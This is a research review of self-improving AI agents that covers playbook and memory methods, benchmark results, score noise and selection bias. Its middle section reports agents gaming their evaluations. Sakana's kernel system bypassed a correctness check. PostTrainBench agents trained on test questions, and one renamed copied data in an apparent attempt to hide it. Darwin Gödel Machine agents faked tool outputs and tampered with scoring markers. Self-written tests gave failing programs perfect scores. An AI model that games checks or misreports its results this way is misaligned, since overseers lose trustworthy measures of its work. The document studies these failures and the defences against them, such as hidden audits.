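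*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes ACE, a method that builds up a long playbook, whereas GEPA picks one winning prompt. (This is a different team from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine.) Each playbook entry holds one strategy, fact or common mistake, with counts of how often it has helped or done harm. The same model plays three roles. The Generator reads the playbook, attempts a task and marks the entries that helped or misled it. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt, and the correct answer if there is one, and draws out lessons. The Curator writes these up as short entries, which ordinary code merges into the playbook. The Generator then receives the whole playbook for the next task.

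Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as email and payments. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the average score rose from 42.4 to 59.4 when the Reflector had correct answers during training, and to 57.2 when it had only signals such as whether the agent's code ran. The playbook more than doubled the input per task, from about 172,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 366,000. Much of that text is the same every time, so providers can store it and charge less for it. In a test with OpenAI's service, this cut the input bill by 83%.

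A playbook can also keep growing. ACE's design includes removing near-duplicates, but *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the released code only adds entries, without effective pruning. That paper's experiments capped the playbook at 100 entries.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) avoids long inputs by showing the agent only a few memories at a time. It stores each lesson with a title and a one-sentence description. When a task arrives, the agent searches for the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to its instructions. After the task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing a correct answer. The agent then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures, and adds them to the bank.

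On 684 tasks from WebArena, a web browsing benchmark, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents also needed slightly fewer steps. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 3.4.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks where they checked it. When they simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent did about equally well with all of them. This is compatible with the 2023 findings on self-correction because a wrong verdict does less damage here. It adds a poor note that the agent may never retrieve, whereas in self-correction it can spoil the answer itself.

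### Testing transfer to new tasks

The developers of these methods each chose their own benchmarks. EvoAgentBench, published by Gao and colleagues in July 2026, compares GEPA, ReasoningBank and Memento (which retrieves whole past cases) on the same tasks. The methods could learn only from 528 training tasks and were then tested on 267 others. Both sets cover web research, algorithmic programming, software repair and office work, and every test task shares at least one reusable procedure with a training task.

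Gao and colleagues tested each method in 24 settings, each combining one of three models, one of two scaffolds and one kind of work. They ran each pairing of model and scaffold three times.

| Stored experience | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemma-4-31B | Settings with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 49.2 | 36.7 | – |
| Memento | 35.1 | 50.7 | 36.0 | 7 of 24 |
| ReasoningBank | 41.1 | 51.6 | 37.1 | 6 of 24 |
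| GEPA | 38.7 | 52.7 | 42.4 | 4 of 24 |
| Curated skills | 45.0 | 59.7 | 42.5 | 0 of 24 |

The three automatic methods produce small gains on average, but their effects vary widely. GEPA's effect ranged from a loss of 12.3 points to a gain of 20.2. With Qwen3.5-27B on one scaffold, Memento cut the success rate in software repair from 45.8% to 9.5%. Memento's average with this model is negative only because of that setting, since the other seven gained about 2.5 points on average. Most scores have a standard error of 3 to 6 points, so chance could explain many of the smaller losses, but not a drop of 36 points.

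Stored experience didn't reliably reduce the number of turns agents took either. With Gemma, all three methods increased it by 14% to 45%. With the Qwen models, the change ranged from 11% fewer turns to 41% more.

The last row of the table is a reference condition that no customer could use, because it relies on labels that an ordinary agent would not have. Gao and colleagues wrote skills from the training tasks and used the labels to give the agent the right ones for each test task. Scores rose in all 24 settings. The researchers conclude that the training tasks contained enough useful experience, but that the automatic methods extracted it poorly or failed to deliver it to the right task.

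The first half of that conclusion is well supported. It's harder to tell from this experiment whether extraction or delivery was the bigger problem, because the curated skills had several advantages. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could see the correct answers, extracted the procedures from many attempts by three other models, and human experts settled disagreements about which procedures were the same. Giving the automatic methods the same labels, or retrieving the curated skills through an ordinary search, would separate the two explanations.

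As in Evo-Bench, the choice of tasks favours larger gains. Gao and colleagues preferred test tasks that left room for improvement, and they caution that the size of the gains is specific to the tasks they chose.

### Learning on the job

Business customers often need the same kind of work done repeatedly. *FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) imitates this with 120 financial tasks based on real cases. The tasks cover 20 kinds of work, such as analysing a company's accounts or calculating an insurance payout, with six cases of each. The benchmark mixes them in random order, so an agent does unrelated work between one insurance claim and the next.

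After each task, a judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 scores the report against a rubric and explains where it lost points. The agent reads the explanation and updates its memory or skills. Deng and colleagues give each run a frozen control, a copy of the agent that does the same tasks in the same order but has its state reset before each one. All four agents use Qwen3.7-Max, and the results are averages over three runs.

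| Agent | Score with resets | Score with experience | Gain, cases 1–3 | Gain, cases 4–6 | Tokens per task, with experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 71.6 | 89.5 | 14.3 | 21.5 | 765,000 |
| Codex | 71.8 | 91.2 | 15.1 | 23.6 | 688,000 |
| Letta | 73.8 | 91.7 | 13.5 | 22.2 | 504,000 |
| GenericAgent | 74.0 | 83.3 | 6.3 | 12.4 | 218,000 |

These gains are much larger than those in EvoAgentBench. They are also larger in the later cases of each kind of work, as one would expect if experience accumulates. This is good evidence because harder or easier cases would affect the control copy equally. The agents also made fewer compliance errors, such as inventing figures or promising loan approval.

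However, Claude Code used about 141,000 tokens per task without stored experience and more than five times as many with it, mostly because it reflected after each task. These counts don't show whether using the same number of tokens on retries would have improved results as much.

A more serious problem is that all six cases of a given kind share a rubric, so the agent learns from feedback on the first case what the judge will look for in the second. In one example, Claude Code lost points because it had not calculated how much each factor contributed to a change in return on equity. It added the formulas to its skill, and the same calculation earns up to four points in the other cases. A credit analyst may well need those formulas, but the agent is also learning how the judge marks, and the experiment doesn't show how it would do under a judge with other priorities.

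A comparison by Deng and colleagues gives some idea of how much this matters. Agents scored 4 to 8 points lower when they received a complete model answer after each task instead of the judge's comments. Subtracting that difference leaves gains of roughly 5 to 12 points over the resets. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since comments on one's own mistakes are often more useful than a model answer.

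People could also have supplied much of the improvement at the start. Claude Code gained 18 points by learning from experience. A fixed skill based on an expert's workflow gave it a 15-point gain, from 71.6 with no stored experience to 86.7.

### Why gains level off or reverse

An agent seems to learn most of what it will from a set of tasks on its first pass through them. On AppWorld, one pass through the training tasks raised ACE's average by 14.4 points, and up to five passes added only another 2.6. In FinEvo-Bench, the gains were still growing after three cases, but six cases are too few to show where they stop. An agent that scores above 90 out of 100 also has little room to improve.

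Sometimes the search stalls. When Agrawal and colleagues made GEPA always build on its best prompt so far, it kept trying to refine one idea, and its average gain on four benchmarks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search also stalled without its varied archive.

**Irrelevant memories.** Deng and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant memories by having agents work through each kind of task separately, so that they had no memories of other work. Scores rose by 1.1 to 4.2 points. Letta, which loads all its core memories every time, gained the most, and GenericAgent, which loads the fewest, gained the least. But compliance errors became slightly more common, so experience from other kinds of work had helped prevent some of them.

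More storage can also make the right memory harder to find. Claude Code scored 93.7 when it could save only skills and 90.4 when it could save only memories, but 89.5 when it could save both. Judging from the records, it seems to have split its lessons between the two stores and often looked in only one. Irrelevant retrieval could plausibly explain Memento's collapse in software repair too, because Memento is built on the assumption that tasks with similar wording have similar solutions. Gao and colleagues infer this explanation for Memento from the pattern of scores, so it remains a hypothesis.

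**Accumulated errors.** Zhang and colleagues had ACE learn to label figures in financial documents as it worked, without giving it the correct answers. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%, and they suggest that misleading signals had introduced errors into its playbook. But ACE gained 11 points under the same conditions on a second financial task, which involved calculations.

They also planted bad lessons. With one harmful reflection in every five steps, the agent reached 76.1% on the labelling task, compared with 78.3% without any. It did worse than an agent with no playbook only when every step included a harmful reflection. Occasional mistakes are therefore tolerable, at least when the other lessons are based on correct answers.

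A single bad rewrite of an agent's notes can do more damage. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an older method, has a model rewrite all its notes after each task. In one AppWorld run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes. To prevent this, ACE adds separate entries instead of rewriting all the notes.

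When Zhang and colleagues ran GEPA on AppWorld, the resulting prompt included instructions to put files from March in a folder called Rome and files from April in one called Santorini. It also gave the exact wording for a payment request about a cable bill. These details come from particular training tasks and could mislead an agent on others. GEPA gained 4 points on AppWorld, compared with ACE's 17. The narrow instructions may have held GEPA back, but nobody removed them to see whether the score would rise.

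Stored text can help a fixed model only as far as the model can use it. In the financial labelling task, ACE added 7 to 8 points with each of three models but only 2.4 with the weaker Llama-3.3-70B. Using a stronger model to write the lessons made little difference. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 78.3% on the task with its own lessons and 78.5% with GPT-5.1's. In EvoAgentBench, even the curated skills raised Qwen3.5-27B only to 45.0, while the larger Qwen model scored 49.2 with no stored experience. These results fit the idea that a fixed model limits how much stored text can help, but they can't prove it, because better skills might raise the smaller model's score further.

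## When the agent writes or exploits the test that judges it

An improvement loop keeps whatever raises its development signal, so if that signal measures the wrong thing, the agent gets better at the wrong thing. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) compares such an agent to a student who studies only for one exam. Once the student gets full marks, the exam gives them no reason to learn more, no matter how much it left out.

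Loops do need an outside signal, though. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Where is Physical RSI capability from?*, tested this on PhysRSI-eval, a benchmark in which agents control a simulated two-armed robot. They gave GPT-6 Astra six tasks, such as plugging in a charger. After each attempt the agent could revise its code and notes for the next one, which used a new layout of objects. In the last three of six rounds it succeeded in 15 of 36 attempts. When the researchers withheld the grader's score and its reason for each failure, the agent succeeded in only 5 of 36, hardly better than the 3 of 36 it managed when it kept nothing from earlier rounds. When they withheld the earlier camera images instead, it succeeded in 12. The agent evidently learned little from its own records without the grader's feedback, but the numbers are rough because the experiment covers one model and only two practice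 runs per task.

In a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues rank these signals by reliability, from formal verifiers such as proof checkers down to a system's assessment of its own work. They observe that self-improvement has been strongest where the signal is most reliable. Most commercial work falls between these extremes, since a proof checker can't verify, for example, that a reply to an angry customer is good.

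An agent can exploit a fixed test by raising its score without doing the work the test is meant to measure, which researchers often call reward hacking. When the agent also writes the test, the score can become meaningless even without exploitation, because an agent that misunderstood the task when it wrote its code will probably misunderstand it again when it writes the test. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jingjing Jiang, 2026) therefore records which party supplies the goals, feedback and updates in a loop. It also measures performance on tasks the agent does not choose, since an agent that picks its own goals could raise its average by picking easier ones.

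### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics chip. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A language model translates an operation from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into a kernel. The system compares the kernel's output with PyTorch's and feeds any errors back to the model. Once the output matches, several models propose faster versions, and the system checks and times each one. It then shows the models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and prompts them for better ones. The system can also archive successful kernels as examples for later tasks.

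On 250 tasks, the system produced 186 kernels that were at least as fast as PyTorch, and their median speedup was 1.52 times. Lange and colleagues reported speedups of 50 times or more on some operations. The extreme cases got the attention, as the title of *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) shows.

Sakana had published the kernels, and users of the social network X soon ran them. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, one user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speedup, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI attributed the problem to a subtle error in Sakana's code.

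Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* preserves Sakana's correction, dated 22 February, two days after the paper. Sakana credited an outside reader with discovering that the system had found a way to "cheat". A memory flaw in the evaluation code had let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and a kernel can run very fast if it doesn't have to compute the right answer. The company apologised, said it had tightened the evaluation and promised to revise the paper. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha said that preliminary results put the real gain closer to 10% to 100%, or a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times. The original median of 1.52 falls within this range. That doesn't prove the median was right, but it does suggest that the error lay mostly in the largest reported speedups.

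Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, wrote that the system had "essentially marked its own homework". People had written the test, and the system had only found a hole in it, but a fixed test gives little protection if the programs being tested can interfere with it while it runs. The loop also used fast kernels that passed the test as examples for later rounds, so a single exploit could spread.

Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which developed the KernelBench tasks that Sakana used, has since seen several kinds of exploit. *KernelBench v0.1* describes programs that leave the real work to an existing library and programs that do nothing and still pass. The lab tightened its tests in response, and Sakana released its own hardened benchmark, *robust-kbench*. These fixes block known exploits, but a loop that tries thousands of programs may well find others.

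### How often agents exploit a fixed test

The Sakana case is a single incident, and estimating how often agents exploit their tests requires many runs, all of them inspected. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one graphics chip to raise a small language model's score on a benchmark. The model had received only its basic training. The agents were improving another model rather than themselves, but they followed the same loop of changing the training, checking the score and trying again.

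The rules forbade training on the benchmark's test questions, altering the evaluation code and submitting a different model. A separate language model searched each run's code and data for violations. Any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

Claude Opus 4.6 came first, with an average score of 23.2% compared with 7.5% for the untrained models. It also had the most violations, with 12 flags in 84 runs, eight of them on the same coding benchmark. Rank and colleagues report 23 flags against five agents in this extended evaluation. Some agents had trained directly on the test questions, while others had studied the evaluation and written practice material to match it. In one case Opus 4.6 renamed parts of the copied material, which Rank and colleagues interpret as an attempt to hide its origin.

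The paper suggests that more capable agents are better at finding exploits, which is plausible because Opus 4.6 was both the strongest agent and the one flagged most often. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6%, close enough to first place that chance could explain the difference, and it had no flags in any run, so capability may make exploitation easier but evidently doesn't make it inevitable.

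Some of the violations look like mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the test questions of a function-calling benchmark, apparently because they are under "train" in the public dataset. In another run, the same agent noted that it was not allowed to use a service to generate data but did so more than four hours later, probably because the rule had dropped out of its working context. Whether a violation was deliberate matters for judging the agent's character, but the score is worthless either way.

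The rate of one flag in seven runs is specific to these conditions. The models date from early 2026 or before, the agents had received explicit warnings, and the judge could both miss violations and raise false alarms. In earlier trials with simpler prompts, one agent altered the evaluation code and another submitted a model that someone else had already trained. Rank and colleagues then changed the prompts and added the judge. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a later benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, notes that several of PostTrainBench's rules look like patches for behaviour seen in preliminary experiments. A company that runs its own loop without such rules or a judge could have more violations and would be less likely to notice them.

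Agents that rewrite their own code also exploit the tests that judge them. Bhavsar reports in *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* that logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine show agents faking tool outputs and tampering with markers used in scoring. Bhavsar still trusts the system's main result because people kept the verification outside the self-improvement loop. Another precaution is to hide the metric from the agent, as Weco did in AIDE².

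### Agents that write their own tests

None of these precautions applies when the agent is supposed to write the tests. Developers often want it to, because people can't rewrite a full set of tests after every change an agent makes. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) measured how this arrangement affects performance.

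Researchers had agents write programs that play Atari games. Each run began with a weak program and a first set of tests. In each of ten rounds, a language model read the current code and test results, then rewrote both the program and the tests. The tests produced a self-score between 0 and 1. The researchers also measured how well the program played in 30 games whose results the agent never saw.

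Guo and colleagues ran seven models on five games. The models scored all 35 of their final programs at 0.70 or higher, but 15 of those programs played worse than one that pressed buttons at random. GPT-5.5 gave its own program a perfect score on every game.

| Game | GPT-5.5's self-score | Real score | Random play | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.00 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 30.5 |
| Pong | 1.00 | −21.0 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
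| Space Invaders | 1.00 | 271.8 | 148.0 | 1,668.7 |
| Seaquest | 1.00 | 0.0 | 68.4 | 42,054.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.00 | 879.0 | 307.3 | 6,951.6 |

A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the difference between the two sides. GPT-5.5's program scored −21, the worst possible result, because it lost every point of every hidden game. Five of the other six models also ended at −21, with self-scores between 0.83 and 0.96.

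This can happen without cheating. An agent might test whether its paddle moves towards the ball in a few made-up positions, and a program could pass all of those tests and still miss every ball in a real game. The hidden games also differed from ordinary play in ways the agents could not observe, such as sometimes repeating an earlier action, so some of the gap may come from unfamiliar conditions rather than self-testing. But an agent in commercial use also meets unfamiliar conditions, and its self-score would not reflect them.

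Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways the agents failed. Some never found a good strategy, and their tests stopped revealing problems. Others found one and later overwrote it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while nearly all its tests passed throughout. A wrong verdict does more damage here than in ReasoningBank because it can lead the agent to replace a working program with a broken one.

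### Why stricter self-testing did not help

Making an agent's tests stricter can leave it with a worse program. Guo and colleagues tried two rules on Breakout with six models. One rule allowed the agent to strengthen its tests but never to weaken them, and the other required its program to beat a trivial one. Under each rule, four of the six models ended up with worse programs than they did with no rule. Under the first rule, an agent can still add harder and harder tests of a situation that seldom comes up. Under the second, a program that beats the trivial one may still be much worse than an earlier version.

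There is also a mathematical limit on what any acceptance rule can do with the evidence available to the agent. Let α be the probability that the rule rejects a harmless change, and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one. Guo and colleagues show that

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently harmless and harmful changes look to the rule. It is the largest gap between the probabilities of the same observable result in the two cases. If the two kinds of change look identical, TV is 0, and if the rule can always tell them apart, TV is 1.

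The rule accepts harmless changes with probability 1 − α and harmful ones with probability β. Its decision depends only on the observed data, so these probabilities can't differ by more than TV. That gives (1 − α) − β ≤ TV, which rearranges into the bound.

Suppose the rule depends only on whether the agent's tests pass, and they pass for 95% of harmless changes and 90% of harmful ones. Then TV is 0.05, and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.95. A rule that accepts every passing change would reject 5% of the harmless changes and accept 90% of the harmful ones. Tossing a coin gives error rates that add up to 1, so using these tests is barely better. If only 10% of harmful changes passed, TV would be 0.85 and the error rates could be as low as 5% and 10%.

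The bound doesn't show that self-written tests are always this bad, because that depends on TV, which Guo and colleagues do not estimate for their agents. A new test, even one from outside, helps only if harmful changes look different on it.

### An audit that answers only yes or no

Guo and colleagues' remedy is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. The agent still writes tests and uses them to find bugs, but they no longer decide which changes survive. Instead, the system runs the old program and the new one on a fixed set of hidden games and accepts the new one if

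new score ≥ old score − allowance

The allowance is a fixed fraction of the old score, or a fixed minimum if that is larger. With a 10% allowance, for example, the replacement for a program that scores 20 must score at least 18. After a rejection, the system restores both the old program and the old tests. The agent learns only whether the system accepted its change, so after ten rounds it has at most ten yes-or-no answers to help it work out what the audit contains.

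The audit's results determine which changes the loop keeps, so it is not a fully sealed test, despite its name. Guo and colleagues therefore measured final performance on separate games that did not influence those decisions. The table gives those results for Breakout, each averaged over three runs. The ± figure is half the difference between the best and worst runs.

| Model | Every valid change accepted | Agent's own tests decide | Hidden audit decides | Hidden audit, scores revealed |
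|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

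Scores varied widely between runs. Doubao's best and worst runs with the hidden audit were 52 points apart, more than its average score. With only three runs each, most of the individual rows are weak evidence. Still, all six models did better with the audit than without it, which would happen by luck only about once in 64 times if the audit made no difference. Telling the agent its audit scores lowered the average for five models and improved it for none, perhaps because the agent began to tune its programs to those scores.

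It is less certain that the improvement came from hiding the audit from the agent. The conditions in the table did not all use the same number of proposals, so Guo and colleagues ran a smaller comparison, with four of the models, that kept the number equal. The average score was 7.7 when the system accepted every valid change, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided and 15.4 with the hidden audit, so the agent's own tests accounted for 6.2 of the 7.7 points gained. All three versions found about equally good programs during the run, but the version that accepted every valid change then lost an average of 6.9 points from its peak, while the other two lost about half a point. Most of the benefit therefore came from not overwriting a good program. In the larger table, however, letting the agent's own tests decide helped only two of the five models that finished. The two comparisons differ on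 how much the hidden audit adds, and more runs are needed to settle the question.

The audit can also be wrong. In a longer DeepSeek run, it accepted a program that scored 14.2 on the audit games, up from 12.7, although the program's real performance had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later proposals, so the agent kept the worse program.

On three other games, the audit improved the result in 9 of 12 comparisons, made no difference in two, and slightly worsened it in one. An acceptance rule can preserve a good strategy only after the agent finds one. In Pong, GPT-5.5 rose from −21 to −6, which is still a defeat, while DeepSeek and MiniMax stayed at −21.

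A fixed audit also goes out of date when the work changes, so one compromise is to let the evaluator change under supervision. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which learned evaluators evolve alongside the agents they score. A new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better against a fixed set of known correct results, which the evaluators cannot revise.

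## Noise, selection and benchmark overfitting

An agent's score can rise without any improvement in the agent, even when nobody has tampered with the test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. A loop that scores many versions and keeps the best will tend to keep one whose score was partly luck. And if the benchmark is public, its answers may have been in the model's training data.

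### How far an unchanged agent's score moves

*Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the score of an unchanged agent drifts. In its coding test, an agent repairs small Python programs adapted from real software changes, and hidden unit tests check each repair. The agent learns from 80 practice tasks over three rounds and keeps or rejects each update based on its results on 20 validation tasks. It attempts the same 40 held-out tasks once before the first round and again after each round. A frozen control, which learns nothing, follows the same schedule.

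These are the scores of the frozen control in three runs with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| | First test | Second test | Third test | Fourth test | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 67.5% | 67.5% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 7.5 |
| Run 2 | 62.5% | 65.0% | 62.5% | 60.0% | 5.0 |
| Run 3 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% | 12.5 |

All twelve scores come from one agent doing the same 40 tasks. In runs 1 and 3, it passed 26 tasks on the third test and then failed 8 of those 26 on the fourth. Li and colleagues also built a test of office work, on which one frozen control scored 35.0%, 32.5%, 27.5% and 45.0%. Anyone who saw only the first and last scores would have concluded that it had improved by 10 points.

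On a 40-task benchmark, each task is worth 2.5 points, so a few lucky passes can noticeably raise the score. Larger benchmarks are steadier but still noisy. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran three models in two scaffolds ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at two temperature settings. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

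Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always pick its most likely next word, did not remove the variation. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can still change a word, and the agent then builds on that word. In one example, two runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One then looked for the relevant code in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, reports that two identical first attempts at temperature zero had different outcomes on 113 of 980 tasks, or 11.5%.

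These flips only partly cancel out in the total. SelfSearch's two DeepSeek agents each solved 6 more of 120 SWE-bench tasks than the agent they started from. If 11.5% of outcomes flip at random, about 14 of the 120 tasks change, and chance alone produces a net gain of 6 or more about one time in eleven. This is only a rough guide, because the true flip rate for those agents is unknown.

Scores also depend on the computers that run the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same scaffold and tasks, varying only the computing resources. The score was 6 points higher with no resource limits than with strict ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let the agent use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software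 packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic's engineers have also noticed scores changing with the time of day, though they have not measured this. A frozen control therefore needs to run on the same machines and at about the same time as the agent it is compared with.

### Gain, noise band and paired excess

Li and colleagues use their frozen controls to decide whether an agent has learned anything. They define three quantities, all in percentage points:

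- Gain = final score − starting score
- Noise band = the frozen control's highest score − its lowest score, over four tests
- Paired excess = the learning agent's gain − the frozen control's gain in the same run

They count a result as evidence of learning only if the agent's change in score exceeds the frozen control's by more than the band. In run 1, an agent using a simplified version of ACE, the playbook method, gained 12.5 points while the frozen control lost 7.5. The excess was 12.5 − (−7.5) = 20 points and the band was 7.5, so the result passed.

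Li and colleagues tested three methods in three runs each, including a simplified GEPA and a simplified ExpeL, which collects insights from successes and failures. Seven of the nine results passed with DeepSeek, but only two passed with GLM and one with MiniMax. No method passed in every run with all three models. DeepSeek agents had no passing results on the other two task sets, which covered office tasks and manufacturing data.

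Li and colleagues discard a comparison if the learning agent and the frozen control start 10 or more points apart. This rule excludes one GLM agent's apparent excess of 70 points, because the agent scored 5% on its first test while its frozen control scored 72.5%.

The band is a weak standard because it rests on only four tests. An agent passes if its gain exceeds the band plus the control's gain. The control's score fell in all three DeepSeek runs, so the thresholds were only 7.5 − 7.5 = 0, 5.0 − 2.5 = 2.5 and 12.5 − 10.0 = 2.5 points. An agent could pass by solving one more task than at the start in run 1, or two more in runs 2 and 3. The thresholds were this low because all three controls happened to end on their lowest score. Across the nine results, the learning agents gained an average of 4.4 points and the controls lost an average of 6.7, so the controls' decline accounts for 60% of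 the learning agents' average excess over the controls.

Subtracting the controls' decline is right if something at the model's provider made every agent worse during the last test. Such a shared cause is plausible, because three controls would all finish on their lowest score by chance only about once in 64 times. But if the decline was bad luck, subtracting it wrongly adds to the learning agents' measured improvement.

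Even without such a coincidence, an agent that had learned nothing would pass fairly often. The excess combines four noisy scores, so its standard deviation is twice that of one score. The band is the range of four scores, which also averages about twice the standard deviation of one score. The band is therefore only about one standard deviation of the excess, and if the noise is independent and roughly normal, an unchanged agent clears it about one time in six. Chance would then produce one or two passes in nine, well short of seven. But the three methods in each run share a frozen control, so one unlucky control can raise three results at once. The DeepSeek results are decent evidence that the agents learned something, but they are a poor guide to how much.

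More runs would give a firmer answer. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs each of two agents needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With typical noise on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 5-point difference takes 2 runs of each agent, a 2-point difference takes 9, and a 1-point difference takes 36. The DeepSeek controls' scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points on their 40 tasks, so by the same formula, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 10 runs of each agent.

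### Picking the best of many versions

Repeated testing measures the noise in one agent's score. A self-improvement loop also biases the score upward, because it tests many versions and reports the highest score.

Suppose a loop produces 80 versions of an agent, all equally good, and each has a 65% chance of solving any of 40 tasks. A version's score will average 65%, with a standard deviation of

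√(0.65 × 0.35 / 40) ≈ 0.075, or 7.5 points.

The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying gives 2.43 × 7.5 ≈ 18 points. The best version will therefore appear to score about 83%, although it would score 65% on new tasks. (An exact calculation, which allows for scores coming in whole tasks, gives 17.4 points.)

The bias grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks as the test gets larger. Under the same assumptions, the best version exceeds the average by this many points:

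| Versions tested | 40 tasks | 200 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.8 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 80 | 18.3 | 8.2 | 5.2 |

Such a loop would also seem to make steady progress. Chen and colleagues analyse what they call a null loop, in which no proposal is better than the starting agent but the loop accepts any that scores higher than the current best. The second version has a one in two chance of setting a record, the third one in three, and so on. Over 80 versions, the expected number of records after the first is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/80, or about 4. The company's log would show around four accepted improvements that were all due to luck, each with a higher score than the last.

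The 18-point estimate depends on several assumptions. The calculation treats every task as equally uncertain, but a real agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, which reduces the noise. With the 4-point standard deviation of the DeepSeek controls, the best of 80 tests would be about 10 points above the average. But two versions that are equally good overall may solve different tasks, which adds variation that retesting a single agent doesn't measure.

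The calculation also assumes that the versions' scores are independent. Versions descended from one another usually share strengths and weaknesses, so their scores rise and fall together and the highest is less extreme. Chen and colleagues point out that with perfectly correlated errors, the null loop would accept nothing. A rule that accepts only large gains would also reduce the bias. So 18 points is a guide for judging a reported gain, not an estimate of the error in any real one. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench over 80 cycles, using up to 200 tasks. That is more than selection alone would produce with that many tasks, and part of the gain carried over to a second benchmark.

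Developers can check for selection bias directly in two ways. They can score the chosen version on held-out tasks, where its earlier luck gives it no advantage. They can also run the whole loop with shuffled feedback, so that the agent can't learn anything useful from it, and measure how large a gain still appears.

### Retesting the agent and rerunning the loop

Retesting the final agent averages out the noise in its score, but not the luck in which changes the loop proposed and kept. Let σ_loop be the standard deviation of true quality among agents from different reruns of the loop, and σ_test the noise in testing one of them. If a developer runs the loop R times and tests each final agent T times, the average of all the scores has variance

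σ_loop² / R + σ_test² / (R × T)

Testing one agent more times shrinks only the second term. If σ_loop is 5 points and σ_test is 4, running the loop once and testing the result twenty times gives a standard deviation of 5.1 points. Running the loop four times and testing each result five times, also twenty tests in total, gives 2.7. Few studies use the second design, which takes more compute because each run of the loop repeats the whole search.

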